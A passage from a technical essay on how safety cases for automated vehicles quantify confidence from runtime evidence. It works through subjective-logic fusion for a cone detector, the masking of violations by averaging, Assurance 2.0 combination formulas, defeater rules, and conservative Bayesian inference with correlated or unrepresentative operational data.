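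Herd and Heinemann want the rule to raise confidence gradually when a window has no violations and to lower it immediately when any violation occurs. In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other objects hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly.

They also compare the opinions before and after three stretches of driving:

- In a stretch with repeated violations, the claim started with high belief and considerable uncertainty. Belief fell, and the uncertainty turned mostly into disbelief.
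- In a stretch without violations, uncertainty fell and belief rose.
- In a short stretch at night, some uncertainty remained because there were too few observations, which indicates that the engineers should collect more data.

The night drive shows an advantage over a verdict of "no violation", which would be the same after ten frames as after ten thousand. But the scenarios show only that the rule behaves as its designers intended. They don't show whether the resulting confidence matches the detector's actual reliability, or whether the method leads to better decisions than a Bayesian update.

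Herd and Heinemann acknowledge several limits. The method needs accurate runtime data and carefully chosen thresholds, and it may need too much computing power for some existing systems. It assumes that windows are independent, although conditions such as darkness persist from one window to the next. They suggest increasing uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, but leave the details to future work. For example, if the engineers halved the weight of the log's 38 frames after a year without construction sites, the fused opinion would change from (0.925, 0.025, 0.050) to about (0.881, 0.024, 0.095).

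### Testing the update rule

For the two-window log, the reconstructed formula makes no difference after the first window, because *c* is zero. After the second, fusion gives (0.925, 0.025, 0.050). The window's disbelief is 1/12, so the challenger moves a twelfth of the belief into disbelief, and the opinion becomes (0.848, 0.102, 0.050). The three ways of combining the same evidence give:

| Rule | Before deployment | After the first window | After the second window |
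|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | (0.900, 0, 0.100) | (0.983, 0, 0.017) | (0.995, 0.002, 0.003) |
| Cumulative fusion | (0.900, 0, 0.100) | (0.933, 0, 0.067) | (0.925, 0.025, 0.050) |
| Fusion and refuting challenger | (0.900, 0, 0.100) | (0.933, 0, 0.067) | (0.848, 0.102, 0.050) |

With the challenger, one violation has the effect of about four. Belief then takes 52 clean frames to return to the level it had after the first window, compared with five under fusion alone. Herd and Heinemann wanted this prompt drop and slow recovery.

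The size of the drop depends partly on when the violation occurs, which has little to do with the detector. If the window with the violation had come first, the final belief would have been 0.869 instead of 0.848, because the penalty would not have applied to the later clean frames. Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion give the same result in either order. Some dependence on order is reasonable, since a recent violation may be better evidence about current conditions than an old one. But Herd and Heinemann do not derive the penalty from any estimate of how quickly conditions change.

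The length of the window matters more. Belief would end at 0.883 if the monitor assessed all 20 operational frames together, but at 0.617 if it assessed each frame separately and the violation came last. A single violation lowers belief more in a short window because it makes up a larger share of the evidence.

A window containing a violation can raise belief in a claim. Suppose the opinion on the claim is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the monitor then records nine clean frames and one violation. Fusion raises belief to 0.633, and the challenger lowers it only to 0.581, still above the initial 0.5. Herd and Heinemann say that violations cannot increase belief in the claim. Under the reconstruction, this is true of the challenger, but the clean frames in the same window can raise belief by more than the challenger lowers it.

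A more serious problem appears over longer periods. Each clean frame adds a fixed amount of favourable evidence, but each violation removes a fixed proportion of all that has accumulated. After 100,000 clean frames, one violation would turn the equivalent of more than 8,000 of them into violations. If violations continue at a steady rate, favourable evidence eventually stops growing, because each violation removes as much as the clean frames have added since the last one. Total evidence keeps growing, so belief falls towards zero.

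This happens even when the violation rate is well within the claim's limit of one frame in ten. The following figures start from the log's 18 clean frames and assume evenly spaced violations:

| Violation rate | Frames in operation | Belief with fusion alone | Belief with the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 | 100 | 0.942 | 0.711 |
| One in 20 | 1,000 | 0.949 | 0.202 |
| One in 20 | 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.021 |
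| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.914 |
| One in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.638 |
| One in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.110 |

After 1,000 frames with one violation in 20, a Bayesian calculation would make the claim practically certain, while the challenger leaves a belief of 0.202 in it. After 10,000 frames, the challenger's opinion has a disbelief of 0.979 and almost no uncertainty, so the method would express near-certainty that a true claim is false.

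The rule also does not fit a claim that allows no violations, because it lets operation without violations restore belief after a violation has refuted the claim.

### What the belief refers to

Fusion also adds the cones counted in testing to the frames counted by the monitor in operation, as if they were the same kind of observation. Suppose every frame contains five cones and the detector misses two of them. That is 40 per cent, below the monitor's threshold of one half, so every frame counts as clean. Fusion would steadily raise belief in the detector's performance, although the detector finds only 60 per cent of the cones, compared with 95.66 per cent in testing.

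The initial belief of 0.956 is also just the measured recall, adjusted slightly by the two imaginary observations. The formula doesn't include the recall that the claim requires. The test results would very strongly support a claim that recall is at least 90 per cent and count heavily against a claim that it is at least 99 per cent, but the initial belief would be 0.956 for both.

The same confusion arises with the log, because a belief of 0.925 after fusion describes the share of clean frames, whereas the claim is that violations occur in fewer than one frame in ten. Engineers could instead calculate the probability of the claim from the corresponding beta distribution, as a Bayesian would. They could also count whole test campaigns that met or missed the required recall, but they would then have far fewer observations.

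### Prompt response as a reason to depart from Bayes

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating. They argue that violations are safety-critical signals that call for prompt action, whereas their absence is only weak evidence that builds up over time.

Their test data show why this concern is reasonable. Suppose mud covers the camera and all ten frames in a window are violations. Without the extra uncertainty that Herd and Heinemann add, fusion would reduce belief only from 0.956 to 0.952, because ten bad frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The challenger would reduce it to 0.159. A method that adds all observations together assumes that the detector's performance has not changed, which is dangerous when mud covers the camera.

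However, the monitor has already classified all ten frames as violations, so it could immediately raise an alarm or slow the vehicle, whatever happened to the long-term opinion. Engineers could also allow for change by giving old observations less weight or by using a statistical model in which the violation rate can shift. Such a model would react strongly to ten violations in a row but only mildly to the occasional violation that the claim allows. The refuting challenger penalises both cases in proportion to the window's disbelief.

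Herd and Heinemann also suggest that operators might act only when a drop in confidence persists for some time, to avoid unstable reactions. This is sensible, but it delays the response that the immediate penalty was meant to speed up. If missing a real fault is much worse than a false alarm, operators can act at a lower level of suspicion without changing how strongly they believe the claim.

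## Whether combining evidence hides a violation

A safety case contains many claims, but the decision to keep a vehicle on the road depends mainly on the top one. Runtime evidence usually bears on a claim much lower down, such as the claim that the cone detector is reliable. A violation can lower confidence in the detector but barely change confidence in the vehicle, because favourable evidence about everything else outweighs it. Hiding counter-evidence in this way is called masking.

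Assurance 2.0 cannot hide an open defeater in this way, because the defeater makes every claim above it unsupported. Numerical methods have to combine confidence in many claims into one figure, and some ways of combining it hide the violation. Dempster's rule can hide it even when combining evidence about a single claim, as it did when belief in the detector rose after the first bad frame.

### Testing the techniques on their own examples

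*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve published techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one uses weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with a single example that gave a plausible result. Only two teams had gathered empirical evidence, from a student experiment and a survey of safety experts.

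Because a technique can give a plausible result in one case and still be unreliable, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then looked for a variant with an implausible result, which would show that the technique can go wrong. Where possible, they kept the original weights, assessments and combination rules, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse of the technique.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They did not test the other three, because two of the papers contained no worked example to reproduce, and they could not understand the claims in the third, by Hobbs and Lloyd, well enough to vary them sensibly.

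The counterexamples fall into three main groups, and some techniques have more than one problem. In six techniques, good evidence masked missing evidence or counter-evidence. In three, confidence depended on how analysts happened to divide up the hazards. Another three had other faults. In one Bayesian network, for instance, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 per cent.

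### A hazard hidden among twenty-one

The most detailed masking example uses a technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, which rates each piece of evidence for sufficiency (belief), insufficiency (disbelief) and uncertainty. The original argument covered two hazards, and Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21.

Formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, supports the claims that the designers have eliminated hazards H1 to H20. Another claim is that hazard H21, which can still occur, has a probability below one in a million. The evidence for this is some testing and a fault tree analysis, which identifies the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard. Graydon and Holloway then add an operational history in which H21 occurs far more often than the limit allows.

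| Evidence or claim | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for each of H1 to H20 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Fault tree analysis for H21 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Testing for H21 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Operational history for H21 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| Claim about H21, without the history | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Claim about H21, with the history | 0.326 | 0.660 | 0.014 |
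| Claim about all hazards, without the history | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Claim about all hazards, with the history | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

The technique combines the evidence about H21 with Dempster's rule and then averages the 21 hazards with equal weights. The counter-evidence is obvious in the claim about H21, where insufficiency rises from 0.111 to 0.660. It almost disappears in the average:

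(20 × 0.800 + 0.326)/21 = 0.777

A hazard that occurs far too often has reduced the sufficiency of the whole argument by less than 0.03.

Ayoub and colleagues give no exact test for accepting an argument, but they reject one argument because its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. In the 21-hazard argument, uncertainty is about 12 per cent of sufficiency with or without the operational history. The history mainly turns sufficiency for H21 into insufficiency, which this comparison leaves out. Keeping disbelief separate, as Herd, Kelly and colleagues do when they carry defeaters through an argument, therefore helps only if somebody checks it before the averaging.

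Averaging can hide lapsed support too. In another variant, somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for H20, so the proof does not show what it should. Graydon and Holloway give this proof an insufficiency of 0.9, and the sufficiency of the whole argument is 0.765. They acknowledge that an uncertainty of 0.9 might be more appropriate, since a faulty proof does not show that the hazard remains. The overall sufficiency would still be 0.765.

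They then redefine H1 to H19 as a single hazard, which leaves three hazards. They report that sufficiency drops from 0.765 to 0.079 even though the system and evidence are unchanged, so the technique would now reject the argument. The 0.079 is wrong because they divided by 21 instead of three. The correct sufficiency is 0.555, with an insufficiency of 0.370 and an uncertainty of 0.075. The criticism still holds, because a change in wording should not lower confidence from 0.765 to 0.555. But uncertainty remains low relative to sufficiency, so the technique would probably accept both versions.

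### Masking in other techniques

The Bayesian network that Denney, Pai and Habli built for a drone has a similar weakness. One of its claims is that the pitot probe, which the drone needs to measure its airspeed, rarely fails. Graydon and Holloway supposed that the probe fails more often than that claim allows. The most likely level of confidence in the top claim fell only from *high* to *medium*, because the network averages confidence in the probe with other considerations. Graydon and Holloway had to reconstruct the weights by trial and error, but any weighted average would have this problem to some extent.

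The technique of Duan and colleagues hides a failure in a different way. Their example is an airport X-ray scanner, which must not expose passengers to too much radiation. Graydon and Holloway assigned 0.95 belief to a proof that the software is correct and 0.95 disbelief to a failed test. Combining the two gives the software claim 0.49 belief and 0.49 disbelief. Belief in the claim above it, that the designers have eliminated all causes of excess radiation, falls only from 0.94 in the original example to 0.90. The technique uses an "or" rule to combine the software with a timer interlock, but that rule is suitable only if either safeguard would be enough alone.

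Adding a weak code inspection that finds no problem raises belief in the software to 0.51. But the test may have failed because of a wrong compiler setting, which neither a proof about the source code nor an inspection of it would reveal. In that case, the agreement between the proof and the inspection would be no reason to doubt the test.

Engineers normally investigate a failed test before they decide to overlook it. Graydon and Holloway worry mainly that engineers could use a high overall confidence figure as an excuse not to investigate. They do not consider this a fatal flaw or claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong, but they conclude that calculated confidence should not be the only check for problems in a safety case.

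### Averaging, multiplying and adding doubts

A simpler calculation shows how much the result depends on the combination rule. Suppose a claim rests on 21 subclaims, each with a confidence of 0.99, and a violation then reduces the confidence in one of them to 0.2.

| Rule | All subclaims at 0.99 | One subclaim at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.990 | 0.952 |
| Product | 0.810 | 0.164 |
| Fréchet lower bound | 0.790 | 0 |

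The product is the probability that all the subclaims are true if they are independent. The Fréchet lower bound is the lowest that this probability could be, whatever the dependence between them. It assumes the worst case, in which no two subclaims are ever false together unless their doubts are too large to avoid it, so the doubts add up:

lower bound = max(0, 1 − sum of the doubts)

Here the doubts are twenty times 0.01 plus 0.8, which makes 1, so the bound is zero.

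The probability that all 21 subclaims are true also has an upper limit of 0.2, because it cannot exceed the probability of the least probable subclaim. The average of 0.952 is far above this limit. If exactly one of 21 equally likely situations will arise, and each subclaim is that the vehicle handles a different one, then 0.952 is the probability that the vehicle handles the situation that arises. The average may therefore be a reasonable estimate for the next journey, but it greatly overstates confidence that the engineers have controlled every hazard.

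Averaging also hides a violation more as the argument gets deeper. If every claim has five equally weighted subclaims, a subclaim three levels below the top can change confidence in the top claim by at most 1/125, or 0.008.

Multiplication makes the bad subclaim visible, but exaggerates the effect of small doubts. Twenty-one subclaims at 0.92 have a product of 0.17, almost the same as the product of twenty good subclaims and one very bad one. Graydon and Holloway found this problem in Cyra and Górski's technique. In their example with twenty hazards, the assessors are sure that the designers have controlled four, have very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique gives very low confidence that the system is safe, the same result as when the assessors are sure about nineteen hazards and have almost no support for the twentieth. Engineers can treat a low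 result as a warning that something may be wrong, but they have to look at the individual hazards to find out what.

The two-window log has a much smaller effect under any of these rules. The violation in the second window lowered the probability of the detector claim from 0.953 to 0.912. If the other twenty subclaims each have probability 0.99, the average falls from 0.988 to 0.986, the product from 0.779 to 0.746, and the Fréchet bound from 0.753 to 0.712. A dashboard that rounded the average to the nearest per cent would show 99 per cent before and after the violation.

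### Choosing a formula to suit the argument

In earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby multiplied confidence or added doubts at every step. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low and depended little on what the argument actually said. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims relate to each other. With three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results vary widely:

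| Relationship between the subclaims | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They address the same concerns in independent ways | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.900 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities, 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
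| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.612 |
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Fréchet lower bound | 0.550 |

Bloomfield and Rushby think of each subclaim as removing some of the concerns about the claim above it. Testing and static analysis, which examines software without running it, might both address the concern that a program contains unreachable code. If their errors are independent, 95 per cent confidence from one and 90 per cent from the other give 99.5 per cent together. The claim still logically requires both subclaims to be true, but it can be more probable than either one.

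They treat hazards as separate parts of the risk and take a weighted average of the confidence about each. In their example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard, 30 per cent from another and 10 per cent from all other cases. With confidence of 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, the average is 90.5 per cent. If a violation reduced confidence about the remaining cases from 80 to 5 per cent, the average would still be 83 per cent, because each hazard can lower the average only by up to its weight.

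The weights do help with the arbitrary division of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent, whose average is 72.5 per cent. Replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call the example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large campaign. That holds for tests, but a single proof might cover ten hazards equally well. Dividing the original weight of one half among the ten new subclaims is a better answer, because it keeps the average at 72.5 per cent. The method allows this, provided the engineers base the weights on risk instead of giving each hazard an equal share.

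The formula can also prevent masking. Assurance 2.0 records the conditions for a reasoning step in a *sideclaim*, for example that the list of hazards is complete. The method multiplies the combined confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim. If combined confidence in the subclaims is 90 per cent and the engineers are 85 per cent confident that the hazard list is complete, the result is 76.5 per cent. If their confidence in the list is 0.1 per cent, the result is 0.09 per cent, whereas the Bayesian network with the same problem stayed at 86 per cent.

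The choice of formula therefore determines whether a bad subclaim is visible in the combined result, and engineers have to choose correctly. An assessor who treats two essential safeguards as alternatives will get the same misleading result as in the X-ray example.

### Resolving defeaters before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Their main reply to Graydon and Holloway is that nobody should calculate confidence for such an argument. Engineers must first resolve every defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt, and show that the argument is logically sound. Reviewers would not accept a subclaim with a confidence of 0.2 as true, so the claims above it would be unsupported and the assessment would stop there.

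Their claim that the method is not susceptible to the counterexamples is therefore fair if "method" includes the logical check, but the arithmetic alone would still give 0.952.

In operation, an open violation therefore never appears as lower confidence. Suppose an engineer records the bad frame in the two-window log as a doubt about the detector. The top claim becomes unsupported, and there is no valid figure until someone resolves the doubt. If the investigation finds that the claim tolerates such a frame, the calculation can resume with 0.912 for the detector, and the average in the earlier example goes from 0.988 to 0.986. A manager who sees only those two figures will not know that the safety case was unsupported in between.

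The record of the investigation has to include that information. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording why a defeater was dismissed and what assumptions were behind that reason, so that reviewers can check the decision. Without such a record, engineers could wrongly dismiss a violation and then calculate a high confidence figure from an argument that looks entirely favourable.

The check also depends on somebody raising the defeater. Assessing all 38 frames together can mask a violation within the evidence, below the level where the logical check applies.

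The check also doesn't deal with many small doubts. Suppose reviewers accept any subclaim with a confidence of at least 0.9, and all 21 subclaims have a confidence of exactly 0.9. Each passes, and the average is 0.9, but if the subclaims are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 0.11. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend multiplying confidences and adding doubts as supplementary warnings, and either would be useful here.

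### Rules for defeaters in numerical methods

Another reply is to keep defeaters in the calculation and specify how they must affect it. Diemert and Weber refer to twelve rules that they and two colleagues published in 2024. Diemert later dropped one as redundant. These are the most important for masking:

- Adding a credible defeater must lower belief in the claim it challenges.
- If belief in a defeater rises, belief in the claim must fall or stay the same.
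- Resolving a defeater must not lower belief in the claim.
- A claim can reach maximum belief only if engineers have resolved every defeater against it.
- An unresolved defeater must have a value that the method can carry up the argument.
- Engineers must be able to set the importance of a defeater separately from how strongly they believe it.

An open violation can then lower confidence by degrees, as in the extended Bayesian network. If the engineers enter the violation as a defeater, the twelve rules also forbid the increase in belief that Dempster's rule produced. Certus checks every user-written combination rule against the twelve before it calculates anything, so it can catch one that moves confidence in the wrong direction.

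However, the rules specify the direction of a change and not its size. Diemert's adaptive cruise control example shows why this matters. In the extended Bayesian method, the subclaim that the disengaged system will not request braking or engine torque has a belief of 0.70 and a weight of 1. The subclaim that it cannot affect the vehicle in any other way has a belief of 0.80, because the defeater about unintended effects on the car's electronics has a belief of 0.20, and Diemert gives this subclaim a weight of only 0.2. Belief in the safety claim above them is then:

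0.70 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.67

If engineers confirm that the cruise control does interfere with the electronics, belief in the second subclaim falls to zero, and belief in the safety claim becomes 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. Diemert treats 0.5 as complete uncertainty, so 0.56 still represents slight belief that the system is safe. The calculation satisfies every rule about the direction of change. When Diemert applied Certus to the same argument, strong belief in the same defeater made the safety claim *very opposed*. The difference comes entirely from how Diemert combined the subclaims.

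The default averaging rule in Certus can also hide how severe a problem is. If twenty subclaims are *very high* and one is *very opposed*, the average rounds down to *high*. It also rounds down to *high* if the last subclaim is *high*, so a minor weakness and a serious one lead to the same grade.

Diemert describes three ways to interpret defeaters, which differ in how they let favourable evidence hide a violation. Under the *strict* interpretation, any unresolved defeater, however weak, completely defeats its claim. Favourable evidence therefore cannot outweigh the defeater at that claim, but engineers cannot express small doubts. Under the *deductive* interpretation, a defeater can lower belief by degrees, and resolving it only restores the belief it removed. The *eliminative* interpretation lets engineers gain belief by resolving defeaters, even without direct support for the claim, so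 they could offset a serious violation by listing and refuting many trivial doubts. Gohar and colleagues warn about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

Engineers can use different interpretations in different parts of an argument, for example by allowing degrees for most claims but setting a minimum confidence, or a maximum disbelief, for each essential claim. In the 21-hazard example, a limit of 0.5 on insufficiency would have raised an alarm at H21, where insufficiency reached 0.660, regardless of the average. With a minimum of 0.9 for the cone detector, the single violation in the log would lower confidence to 0.912 without raising an alarm, but a run of bad frames would raise one. Good results elsewhere could no longer cancel the warning, though someone still has to decide which claims are essential and where to set the limits.

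## Whether clean operation should raise confidence

In the two-window log, the first ten clean frames raised the probability of the detector claim from 0.865 to 0.953, while none of the defeater rules changed its verdict. Raising confidence after clean operation is useful when a claim tolerates fairly frequent failures, because a few dozen frames can then help distinguish a good detector from a bad one. It is dangerous when the claim concerns failures so rare that even a bad system would probably have a clean record so far, or when the record is clean for reasons unrelated to safety.

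### What operation alone can establish

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of about one failure in 10⁹ hours. They add that if engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of completing another *n*. The uniform prior gives the same answer. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is:

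(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

This is about one half when *m* equals *n*. Assuring a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours by testing alone would therefore take about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

The numbers for cars are less extreme. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that automated vehicles would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. This is confidence in the classical sense, meaning that vehicles exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Those same vehicles would have a 99 per cent chance of completing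 their first million miles without a fatality, so a clean first million provides almost no evidence about whether automated vehicles are safer.

### What prior confidence adds

Airliners enter service without 115,000 years of testing because engineers have other reasons to trust them, such as design reviews and mathematical proofs. Suppose these reasons give a system a 0.9 probability of having no fault, and a 0.1 probability of having a fault that makes it fail once in 100 demands. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a reactor shutdown.) After *n* clean demands:

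P(no fault) = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

The probability that no fault is present rises from 0.9 to 0.961 after 100 clean demands and to 0.999 after 500. It rises this quickly because the calculation assumes that a fault would cause a failure once in 100 demands on average. If a fault caused a failure only once in 10,000 demands, 500 clean demands would raise the probability from 0.9 to just 0.904.

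Engineers rarely know how often an undiscovered fault would cause a failure. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo and others introduced in 2011, lets them leave this rate unspecified. They state only the parts of the prior that they can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those parts.

For example, suppose the system has completed 100 demands without failure and engineers want to know whether it will complete another 1,000. The least favourable failure rate is then about one in 400, because a faulty system with that rate would probably pass the first 100 demands but fail during the next 1,000. Even so, the probability of completing the further 1,000 is at least 0.927. The uniform prior, which includes no special confidence in the system, gives only 0.09.

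This is why Bloomfield and Rushby can say that with strong prior confidence, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* likely. They also describe a way to "bootstrap" confidence. When an aircraft type enters service, its operators need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months. If those months are clean, they provide evidence for a larger fleet over a longer period. But at first nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, so a mistake in the prior puts the first passengers at risk.

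### A worst case for automated vehicles

Zhao and colleagues apply CBI to the fatality rate of automated vehicles. Engineers state a confidence *θ* that the rate is no higher than a design goal *ε*. They want to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit *p*. If there have been no fatalities, the worst prior puts all the favourable probability at *ε* and all the rest just above *p*. After *n* clean miles, confidence in the limit is then:

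*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ/[*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In their example, the limit is the human fatality rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. Engineers who start out 90 per cent confident that they have met the goal need 69 million miles without a fatality to become 95 per cent confident that the rate is within the limit, while those who start out 10 per cent confident need 476 million. No amount of driving without a fatality can support a claim that the rate is lower than the goal, because the engineers have not specified how probable lower rates are.

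The method also allows for observed failures. For a stricter limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the formula above gives engineers with 90 per cent prior confidence a requirement of about 186 million miles if no fatality occurs. If one occurs, they need 3.88 billion miles, about 21 times as many.

The increase is this large because the worst prior changes after a failure. Under the new prior, if the vehicles are safe, they are so safe that a fatality was extremely unlikely. Zhao and colleagues limit how safe the vehicles can be by setting a lowest credible rate of one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre can fail even on a car with perfect software. If engineers could justify a lowest rate of one in 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles. If they could not rule out a rate of zero, worst-case confidence would drop to zero after one fatality and stay there.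 The amount of clean driving needed after a failure therefore depends heavily on the lowest credible rate, which is hard to check.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that confidence also depends on how much detail the log records. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, a finite amount of clean operation restores confidence. If it also records which kind of failure occurred, worst-case confidence can stay at zero however much clean operation follows, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. Engineers can avoid this if they can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, but recovery may still take about a thousand times as much clean operation as it would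 with the less detailed log.

If a log doesn't record what kinds of failure occurred, a calculation that seems cautious can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible combination of failure kinds and using the lowest result.

### Frames that repeat one another

These calculations treat each observation as separate evidence, but ten frames from the same second of driving show the same cones in the same light. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model that allows for this. It has two parameters: the overall violation rate *x*, and the probability *λ* that one violation follows another. The probability of *n* clean frames in a row is:

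(1 − *x*)[1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

A detector that violates its threshold in one frame in ten only just fails the claim in the two-window log, and if the frames are independent, it has a 35 per cent chance of producing ten clean frames. If *λ* is 0.9, so that bad frames come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 81 per cent. Two independent clean frames would have the same probability, so the ten correlated frames provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. With this correlation, and if the 18 frames from before deployment were independent, the first window would raise the probability of the claim from 0.865 to about 0.89, instead of 0.953.

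Engineers may not know whether their observations are correlated. Suppose they are 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and want to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table compares worst-case confidence when they are certain that demands are independent with the result when they allow a 1 per cent probability of positive correlation:

| Clean demands | Certain of independence | 1 per cent doubt |
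|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.881 | 0.873 |
| 50,000 | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| 100,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.965 |
| 500,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.336 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.003 |

If there is doubt about whether test outcomes are independent, clean operation eventually lowers confidence. In the worst case, the outcomes are so strongly correlated that the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands could then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999. Salako and Zhao suggest this might happen because the tests are all easy or because the procedure for judging them misses failures.

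The fall to 0.003 occurs partly because the worst prior assumes that a good system fails at a rate of exactly one in 100,000 demands, and such a system would be very unlikely to pass a million demands. A system with a lower failure rate would explain the clean record just as well as faulty tests would, so the fall does not prove that the system is bad. The result is more useful as a warning that, beyond some point, engineers should check the tests instead of running more of them.

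Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system may have no faults at all. With a 70 per cent prior probability of perfection and the same 1 per cent doubt, it rises towards a ceiling of about 0.986. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a few failures can also help. The failures rule out the possibility that every outcome is the same, so worst-case confidence can eventually approach certainty, although this takes many more clean demands. In the two-window log, the violation at least shows that the monitor can register a bad frame, which the 28 clean frames before it could not show.

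### Records that would have been clean anyway

Clean operation is less informative when the monitor misses violations. With a perfect monitor, a detector that violates its threshold in one frame in ten has a 5 per cent chance of producing 28 apparently clean frames. If the monitor catches only half of the bad frames, the chance rises to 24 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point with their invented network for software testing. With a weak test oracle, correct software passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33 per cent of the time. A pass therefore only about triples the odds that the software is correct. If engineers first establish that the specification is easy to test, incorrect software passes 13 per cent of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by more than seven.

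Safety systems can also hide what would have happened without them. If a vehicle brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that to tell which, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

The record may also leave out the worst cases. During the Second World War, the American military examined returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The engines had the fewest bullet holes per square foot, but the statistician Abraham Wald saw that planes hit in the engine often did not return. Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to show that evidence can be accurate but support a different claim from the one intended. A cone detector's log would also miss the worst cases if human drivers took over at the most confusing construction sites.

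Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a falling rate of human takeovers as evidence of safety. Drivers might take over less often because the vehicle has improved, or because they trust it more and pay less attention.

### Letting old evidence lapse

Evidence from one version of a system may not apply to the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing. This prevents a harmful update from being credited with an earlier version's good record, but it discards a lot of relevant evidence when the change is small.

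Zhao and colleagues let engineers carry over part of the evidence from an old version to a new one by stating how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe. In their example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles, and if 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the engineers no longer state any direct confidence that the new version meets the design goal. The same method applies when a vehicle moves to a new city.

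This judgement is still needed when past versions show an improving trend. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the latest update may have made the vehicle worse, and a model fitted to the trend would not reflect this until the next failure.

When conditions change gradually, engineers can give old observations less weight. Halving the weight of all 38 frames in the log would lower the probability of the claim from 0.912 to about 0.76. Engineers could also reduce the weight continuously, for instance by keeping 90 per cent of it whenever a new window of ten frames arrives. The total weight would then never exceed the equivalent of 100 frames, which is enough for a claim about one frame in ten. But a claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 frames needs about 3,000 clean frames for 95 per cent confidence, so a method that discounts old frames quickly enough to follow changing conditions may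 be unable to support claims about rare failures.

Fading also reduces the weight of violations. This is reasonable if the conditions that caused them have passed, but a fault that nobody has investigated does not become less serious with age. A defeater can record that the fault is unresolved even after the violation has lost almost all its weight in the count.

### Treating the conditions as claims

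People who favour defeaters can reply that positive evidence depends on conditions which are themselves claims, and that each is open to challenge. In Assurance 2.0, engineers can record these conditions as sideclaims. For the two-window log, the conditions and some possible challenges are:

| Condition | Possible challenge |
|---|---|
| The frames resemble future driving | All of them show daylight |
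| The frames are independent | All ten in a window come from the same second |
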